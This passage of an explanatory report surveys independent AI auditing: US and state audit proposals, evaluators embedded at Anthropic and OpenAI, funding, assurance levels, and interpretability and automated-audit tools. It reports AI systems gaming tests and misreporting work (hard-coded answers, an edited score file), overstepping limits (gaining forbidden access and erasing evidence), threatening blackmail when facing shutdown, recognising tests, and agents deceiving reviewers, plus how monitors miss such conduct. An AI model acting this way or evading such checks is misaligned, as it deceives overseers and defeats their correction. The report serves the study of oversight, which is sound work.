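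Congress has two proposals for independent audits but has passed no law. A June discussion draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, the main licensor of IVOs. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill.

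### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers moved faster than legislators. On 12 September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

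On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary, one-page White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

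Anthropic then gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosafety group SecureBio, for instance, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

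OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims. One is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, and another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. This arrangement is fairly close to what Barnett and Thiergart wanted, which was for developers to state their assumptions and defend them before outside experts. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

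In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

A dispute in early October made the rule about conversations more important. OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that account and said it was committed to bringing in external assessors.

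Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could make employees more cautious, and auditors may depend more on employees than on documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

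But he also thinks that working alongside those people makes it harder to criticise them, because the auditors have desks in the company and go to its Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compared it to banking, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But those inspectors are backed by the state, while METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation.

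### Where the money came from

METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported in its tax filing for 2024. The same month, Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round.

METR's figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, put about $38 million into Canary, a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its own share at about $17 million, which is more than all its contributions that year, so some of the money was probably counted later. If donors paid the $71 million over three years,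 METR would receive about $24 million a year, which is less than twice its 2024 contributions but still a large increase.

The dates rule out several explanations for METR's fundraising. METR raised the money between about mid-February and mid-August. The pledges, the White House accord and Newsom's signing of SB 813 and AB 1405 all came in September, after the fundraising had ended. Illinois passed its law in July and won't require an audit until 2028. The Hugging Face attack also happened in July, so it could explain only commitments made in the final weeks.

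METR's growth had started earlier. Its *November 2025 progress report* told donors that each of METR's three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. Its *February 2026 progress report* says METR was "investing heavily in hiring". The Canary grant also came well before any state had passed an audit law. RAND (2024) described that project as a response to the fast-growing risks of AI.

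The most likely cause is that AI systems were becoming more capable, which worried some wealthy donors. The laws may have helped indirectly, since donors and investors can act on a rule before it applies. Founders Pledge (2026), an organisation that advises donors, cites the EU's new enforcement powers and a US executive order on testing models for hacking ability, alongside the danger of models that could help make biological weapons. The link to law seems more plausible for Vals AI, whose investors presumably expect paying customers. But its tests are useful to any business choosing a model, even when the law doesn't require an audit.

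### People or tools

Evaluators seem to lack staff more than money. METR had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 by October 2026. The $71 million would come to more than $1.4 million per employee. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete with AI companies for staff. A law that only gave evaluators more money might therefore raise salaries before it produced many new tools.

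METR said the new money would pay for studying what AI systems can do autonomously, tracking recursive self-improvement, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Most of that work is skilled labour, although researchers often have to build their own tests. For Canary, RAND and METR explicitly promised to develop tools that every frontier developer could use before release, and to share them so that new evaluators could start more cheaply.

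Some of METR's recent work improves methods without producing a tool. In 2026 it carried out a risk assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The assessment also showed that an evaluator could assess a whole company at regular intervals, instead of one model at release.

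METR has also tested the developers' own safety tools. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood. Both exercises revealed previously unknown weaknesses. This testing resembles the qualification of aircraft software tools, in which the tools used to check software are themselves checked, but no law required it at either company.

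The clearest new instrument came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. An outside tester normally faces a choice between showing a developer its questions, which the developer could then train the model to answer well, and asking for a copy of the model, which the developer doesn't want to hand over. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI and Google avoided both when testing Google's Gemini:

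1. Both sides inspected and approved the code that would run the test.
2. Google provided a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that other programs cannot read. The hardware vouched that the approved code, and nothing else, was running there.
3. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model went into the enclave.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

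The test ran without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights. This method is useful for any test that a developer could otherwise prepare for. However, it provides only behavioural evidence, and because AVERI published no safety score, the public learned that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed. No audit law required the test, but Google may have wanted to show that outside testing need not expose its secrets, which would be valuable if such laws were coming.

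### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's design for audits. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release.

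The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is the best that evaluators do now. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
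- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects, and neither the technology nor the organisations yet exist to do it.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is also out of reach.

The top level is demanding because an AI company could imitate Volkswagen by giving auditors a well-behaved version of a model and using another one internally. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for every important model and the computing power used to train it, and be sure the records were complete. Giving METR's researchers laptops at Anthropic probably brings their work close to AAL-2, since they can look beyond a single model, but it doesn't let them rule out undisclosed projects.

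Even AAL-1 depends on tests with serious limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR it is very difficult to make sure results apply outside the test settings. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said cheating and evaluation awareness are both becoming more common.

Brundage and colleagues ask donors, governments and developers to fund research on the two upper levels, and ask the leading companies to try them out early. They would pay for the tools before requiring their use, whereas a technology-forcing rule would impose the requirement first. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other groups that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the recommendation, though probably few people outside such groups know enough to write it.

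### How much access an auditor needs

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model, and companies usually refuse because they fear for their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three things:

- Access started with the model's final answer, then added the raw score or word probabilities behind it, then its internal layers one at a time, working back from the output.
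- Data meant how many questions the auditor could put to the model.
- Compute meant how large a probe the auditor could use.

Researchers trained probes on different combinations of question count and internal access, and recorded the best accuracy each combination allowed. If two combinations do equally well, a company and an auditor can negotiate over which to use. For example, if an auditor with 1,000 questions and no internal access did as well as one with 200 questions and some access, the company could keep its internals private by answering 800 more questions.

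| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger probe |
| Noticing that the developer has swapped an answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Internal access, especially to early layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first internal layer the auditor could see |

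The fairness result makes statistical sense. Suppose hiring software passes 40 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, a gap of 15 points. An auditor who checks 50 of each could be off by 18 points, while one who checks 5,000 of each would usually be within 2. Reading the model's internals doesn't show who will apply. This suggests that New York City's hiring auditors mostly needed better data to measure bias, though they would still need access to the model to find out what was causing it.

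In the second task, the developer receives one question and reports the model's response to a different one. For example, a company might run a woman's application as a man's and return the favourable result. An auditor can't tell from a "yes" alone which application produced it. Early layers helped most in detecting the swap, presumably because they still hold much of the original input. But a company willing to swap answers might also forge the internal readings, and the auditor would then need something like AVERI's enclave to know what had run.

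Once the auditor could see one internal layer, extra questions and larger probes modestly improved lie detection. On kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe still did. With more access, an auditor may just learn more about the particular lies in the training examples.

In these laboratory experiments, the classifiers in the fairness task had only five inputs and learned from artificial data, and the largest language model was far smaller than a frontier one. Goyal and colleagues also needed known correct answers to train their probes, which a real auditor seldom has. They describe their scores as a lower limit because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Even so, the results count against writing one fixed level of access into law, since the best use of a company's cooperation depends on what the auditor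 is looking for.

### Private verifiers and who pays them

The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed IVOs in June 2025 and later helped draft the FRONTIER AI Act. Gillian Hadfield, who sat on Newsom's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed the idea earlier under the name "regulatory markets". Under their proposal, the government would set the goals and license private regulators, and companies would have to hire one. Competition would lead the regulators to develop better methods than a government agency could write down in advance.

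Competition between licensed verifiers could produce better tools. Suppose two verifiers both meet the state's standard, but one has automated an examination that takes the other six weeks. A developer with a release date will choose the faster one, which gives both verifiers a reason to invest in automation. But developers will also shop for lenient verifiers, as Anthropic predicted in its framework. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted.

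Fathom wants the government to license evaluators. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without licensing, evaluators who depend on the big AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would work if the licensing body could tell a lenient evaluator from a thorough one. It might do this by giving evaluators a model with planted faults and counting how many each one finds. If it checked only qualifications and paperwork, the market would probably reward evaluators for being fast and lenient, as it seems to have done with hiring audits in New York. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

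*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives one example of an auditor that failed and one of an inspection body that succeeded. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In Germany, more than 20 entrepreneurs responded to a fatal boiler explosion in 1865 by founding an association to inspect boilers, which became the first TÜV, now a well-known name in safety inspection. That association also insured the boilers, so it could lose money if it missed a fault, whereas an AI verifier paid by the developer loses nothing directly.

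Refusing fees from developers removes only part of the pressure on auditors. METR is funded by donations and says it has not accepted payment from frontier developers for evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. One of its staff, Rif Saurous, still told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the auditor registry law, has heard the same from evaluators and wonders what they leave out of their reports to be invited back.

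Anthropic is paying directly for another group, from Accenture's AI business Faculty, to test its safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic called the work urgent and said that pooled or government money should fund it in the long run. Siegel-Singh also favours pooled funding. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several groups access on equal terms and full editorial control, so that no group's access would depend on how tactful it was.

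The California panel's idea of having officials assign auditors would go further, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark were counting on. An auditor with a faster or more sensitive method would benefit only if officials noticed and gave that auditor more work.

People also disagree about how a mandate affects the quality of an audit. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks that companies do the minimum when they conduct an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York City's experience supports O'Shaughnessy's view, but the city's rule was weak, so its experience doesn't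 show what a strong rule would do.

Kalkar and colleagues object instead that the planned system concentrates on catastrophic risks from frontier models, while many people will encounter AI through an employer or a bank. They propose that a verifier judge a particular version of a model in a particular use, so the same model might need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI in use, which would gain from this wider market. If lawmakers adopted this proposal, the few qualified evaluators would have many more systems to examine.

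California will have to decide some of these questions first. SB 813 requires applicants to document their methods, but a documented method can still miss most faults. The criteria due by May 2027 could also require applicants to prove that their methods work.

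## Tools that look inside models and automated audits

An evaluator seeking a Californian licence could show that its method works by finding faults that someone else planted in a model. Researchers have tested debugging tools this way since 2025. Anthropic and its research fellows have run many of the published tests, so the company that built the tools often also chose the faults to be found.

Suppose a customer gives a coding model three tests and asks it for a function that finds clashes in a calendar. The model fails to solve the problem, so it writes code that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers. All the tests pass, and the model reports that the function works. An engineer who notices this would want to know what inside the model caused it and where else it might happen.

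### Features and circuits

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which mix together unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to separate these concepts. It has a large dictionary of patterns and must rebuild the activations by adding together only a small number of them. For example, it might rebuild one set of activations as 0.8 times pattern 12, plus 0.3 times pattern 4,071, plus a few dozen others. Because the network can use so few patterns at once, many of the patterns each come to represent a single recognisable concept. Researchers call these patterns features.

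Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another model has to read the passages where a feature is most active and name what those passages have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. By April 2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

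To investigate the calendar fault, the engineer would list the features active while the model wrote the function and look for a suspicious one, such as "made-up data". She could then turn that feature down and repeat the request. If the model stopped cheating, she would have found part of the cause. Anthropic once did the reverse, turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. If she found no such feature, she couldn't conclude much, because the dictionary might lack the relevant one.

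Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". If a model wrote the calendar function honestly, the trace should pass through features for comparing start and end times, whereas if it cheated, the trace might run almost directly from the expected answers in the tests to the code.

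The engineer can check a suspected route by activation patching. She runs the request once with the expected answers visible and once with them blanked out, then copies one component's activity from the first run into the second. If the model cheats 90 per cent of the time when it can see the answers and 10 per cent when it can't, and the copied activity raises the lower rate to 50 per cent, that component accounts for half the difference. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the result can depend on how the researcher altered the second prompt and which score she used, so two careful researchers may identify different components.

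### Putting activations into words

Features and circuits take trained people a long time to read, so researchers have begun training language models to do the reading. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used one as follows:

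1. They ran the model under investigation on some text and saved its activations.
2. They wrote a question for the oracle, with a placeholder symbol for each saved activation.
3. Early in the oracle's processing, they added the saved activations at the placeholders, scaled to match the numbers already there.
4. The oracle answered the question.

The researchers had trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was favourable or which words came just before the activations. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool, although its training data included no activations from models retrained in this way.

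The engineer could save the activations from just before the model starts writing the calendar function and ask the oracle, "Will this code work on new inputs?" But the answer would be hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. The engineer would then learn no more than they could by reading the transcript.

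Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require researchers to ask a question about a model's activations. They make three copies of the model and take activations from the first, which they leave unchanged. They train the second to describe each activation in English and the third to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. The engineer investigating the calendar fault would look for a description such as "only needs to match the three listed outputs".

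The method has already helped debug a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers trace the fault to its cause in the training data, which they could change.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One described a text as mentioning a white jacket when it didn't, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training,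 the descriptions became vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal what caused a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to see whether the mark was responsible. They then asked a judge to decide whether the mark was responsible using a description of the model's activations. The judge's results improved early in the training of the description method and then stopped improving, whatever changes they made to the method. They suspect that activations hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which is much of what an engineer looking for a cause wants to know.

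Further training made the descriptions worse at some other tasks, such as revealing how the model had done a sum. The training rewards any description that helps to rebuild the activation, and repeating the input text would do that quite well.

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, whose output is simpler to read. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. As a model works, the lens lists words that the model may never write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether these patterns affect Claude's answers by swapping one for another. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens shows "spider" partway through its processing. When researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6.

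Anthropic tried the lens on a case much like the calendar fault, from its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While the model typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". *J-Space*, an outside walk-through, has reproduced a small example of the method on an open model. But the lens shows only a few dozen concepts at once, and the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, so it might never show a fault that arose elsewhere in the network.

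### Searching for planted faults

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game. One team trained a Claude model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this. The goal showed up as dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Four other teams had to work out the goal behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools worked in this game by helping auditors trace the habits to the training data that caused them.

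Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, liked the experiment but thought the comparison was uneven because researchers had spent a year improving sparse autoencoders and almost no time on methods that only question the model. By March 2025, people had worked out how to get the same result without the autoencoders, according to Nanda (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control*.

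Anthropic later reran the game without giving the auditor the revealing training data. An auditor using natural language autoencoders found the hidden goal 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. If attempts were independent, 16 attempts would give an 89 per cent chance of at least one correct answer at a success rate of 13 per cent, and about a 39 per cent chance at a success rate of 3 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct answer among up to 15 wrong ones.

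Human auditors are slow, and they cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three AI agents to do some of the work. One investigates a model, another writes tests for a given behaviour, and a third holds hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour. Anthropic reported that 88 per cent of the second agent's tests measured what they were supposed to, and that the third agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. To look for the calendar fault, such an agent would give the model many programming problems, some of them impossible, and read its answers. This might show how often the model cheats and on which problems, but not what inside the model causes the cheating.

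Sheshadri and colleagues built a harder and larger test. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, once with sample conversations and once with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a stronger one, which made 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

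| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus supplying the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations held by Petri, another audit agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

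The three best methods don't look inside the model. They needed a helper model to write many varied prompts, because agents that wrote their own prompts did no better than they did with ordinary chat. Steering models towards honesty hurt the audits because the models confessed to things they hadn't done, and the agents followed up these false confessions.

Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind future frontier models would resemble. They suspect that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that develop across a model's whole training.

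One of the 14 behaviours was essentially the calendar fault. A sparse autoencoder found a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded answers. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Access to a model's internals, which evaluators have struggled to get, is therefore useful only to an investigator who knows how to use the evidence.

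Anthropic has also tested its own release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an audit agent examine three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. They caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Three is a small sample, and a method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in 20. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, which is why the title calls them overt.

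### Automated repair

An engineer who can't find the cause of the calendar fault can still try to train it away. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try this on ten failures. These included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a stand-in for the goal, as the calendar model did. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and get a score from a separate evaluator.

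The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together before taking a root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 40 per cent. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

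The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures, as measured by a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost all the comparisons where an audit agent questioned the model. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and paid for up to eight hours of work on each. The agents beat the researchers' best idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which tends to inflate it.

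Like reinforcement learning from human feedback, this method works without anyone knowing the cause of a failure. The agents need a broad score to improve. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A law that named a single benchmark could lead developers to raise their scores on that benchmark and leave most of the fault in place. The agents would have no score to improve for failures that nobody has learned to measure.

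Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, or it hid a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

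In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published training methods typically use. The trial measured only the ten chosen failures.

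### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. This evaluation awareness sometimes shows in what a model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

Natural language autoencoders suggest that models also recognise tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never wrote that it did. The figure was 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1 per cent in real conversations. These figures may be too high if the network that writes the descriptions can reconstruct the input text and detect a test from that. The low rate in real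 conversations doesn't rule this out, because real conversations seldom look like tests.

An experiment with the J-lens gives better evidence because it changed a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never blackmailed him, but before it wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off those patterns and similar ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The original result alone would have overstated how well the model behaves when it treats a situation as real.

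Test designers can respond by making audits look more like ordinary use. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how easily audit conversations can be told apart from real ones, and used it to test the effect of giving the audit agent real working files and tools.

Many developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Nanda expected this to stay useful for a while, because a model can keep track of only so much at once and has to write down the steps of a hard task. He expected it to fail eventually, because a capable model could work out that people read its reasoning and because some developers already train the reasoning to look presentable. Monitors already miss things that matter, since Anthropic found that a model can recognize a test without writing that down. But the J-lens finding that Claude keeps only a few dozen concepts active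 at once fits Nanda's view that long plans are hard to carry out silently.

### Internal evidence in release assessments

When developers release a frontier model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In its assessment of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and circuit diagrams. Its researchers also used natural language autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain forbidden access to a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

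By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, its system cards regularly included this kind of analysis. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test, it behaved more deceptively. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning and released the model. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests alone could have shown the actions, but not that the model had, in some sense, registered that they were wrong. This matters for debugging because an engineer would treat such a fault differently from one caused by a misunderstanding.

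*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent critique, praises the card's honesty but questions its confidence in some conclusions. It argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write, that the card underestimates the model's ability to recognize tests, and that the evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model being tested. Two Claude models may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Testing by a second developer can help. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic said the exercise had improved its own tools.

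### Nanda's objection

Nanda's team had worked on sparse autoencoders for about a year, but by March 2025 they had largely stopped focusing on them because simpler methods kept performing better. One was the linear probe, the basic classifier that Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supply. On the last two problems the team had tried, a well-written prompt to the model was enough. Nanda saw no hope of an autoencoder recovering a complete and true list of a model's concepts, but he still thought the tool useful for suggesting ideas to puzzled researchers.

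In an essay two months later, Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception, because its tools miss too much and nobody can tell what they missed. He was answering a common argument that researchers must look inside a deceptive model because it could fake its behaviour but not its internal workings. An auditor can learn something by finding signs of deception, but can't certify a model as free of deception because they found none. Nanda would combine several imperfect methods rather than rely on any one.

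People who disagreed with Nanda pointed out, as Seth and Sankarapu later did, that behavioural tests can't expose a model that hides its danger well enough, and concluded that internal evidence is required. Nanda could accept this and still doubt that such evidence would be good enough for a guarantee. Their disagreement matters most for a law that asks developers to prove a model isn't deceptive, and less for debugging, where the engineer already knows of a fault and wants clues. Nanda was very optimistic about interpretability for debugging.

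Later results partly support each side. The J-lens showed the words "secretly" and "fraud" in a model trained to write sabotaged code, even on ordinary requests where its code looked unremarkable. But nobody had trained that model to evade the lens, and Anthropic found that training can also shape what the lens shows. A developer that kept training until the worrying words disappeared might have removed the fault, or might only have stopped the lens from showing it.

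### The 2027 aim

Anthropic's aim for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 is hard to assess, because nobody has listed the problems or defined "reliably". In the essay that set this aim, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He was therefore less confident about this larger goal than the 2027 date suggests.

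The tools have improved quickly since then. In early 2025, auditors needed the training data to win Anthropic's game. By May 2026 they could sometimes win without it, but they still failed at least 85 per cent of the time in an artificial game with one known answer. In AuditBench, methods that only questioned the model did best, and even they missed more than 40 per cent of the planted behaviours. Anthropic would need a large jump in 2027 to meet the aim in any ordinary sense of "reliably". The tools also take a lot of computation. Natural language autoencoders write hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation they describe, so nobody can run them over all of a long transcript.

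### What paid for the tools

| Date | Tools and tests | Legal duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic begins work on the internals of language models | None on testing models |
| 2023 | Researchers apply sparse autoencoders to language models | Proposals |
| March to July 2025 | Auditing game and first audit agents | EU duties passed but not yet in force |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Activation oracles, AuditBench, natural language autoencoders, J-lens | EU duties and California's SB 53 in force |
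| August 2026 | Automated researchers on ten failures | EU can fine developers |

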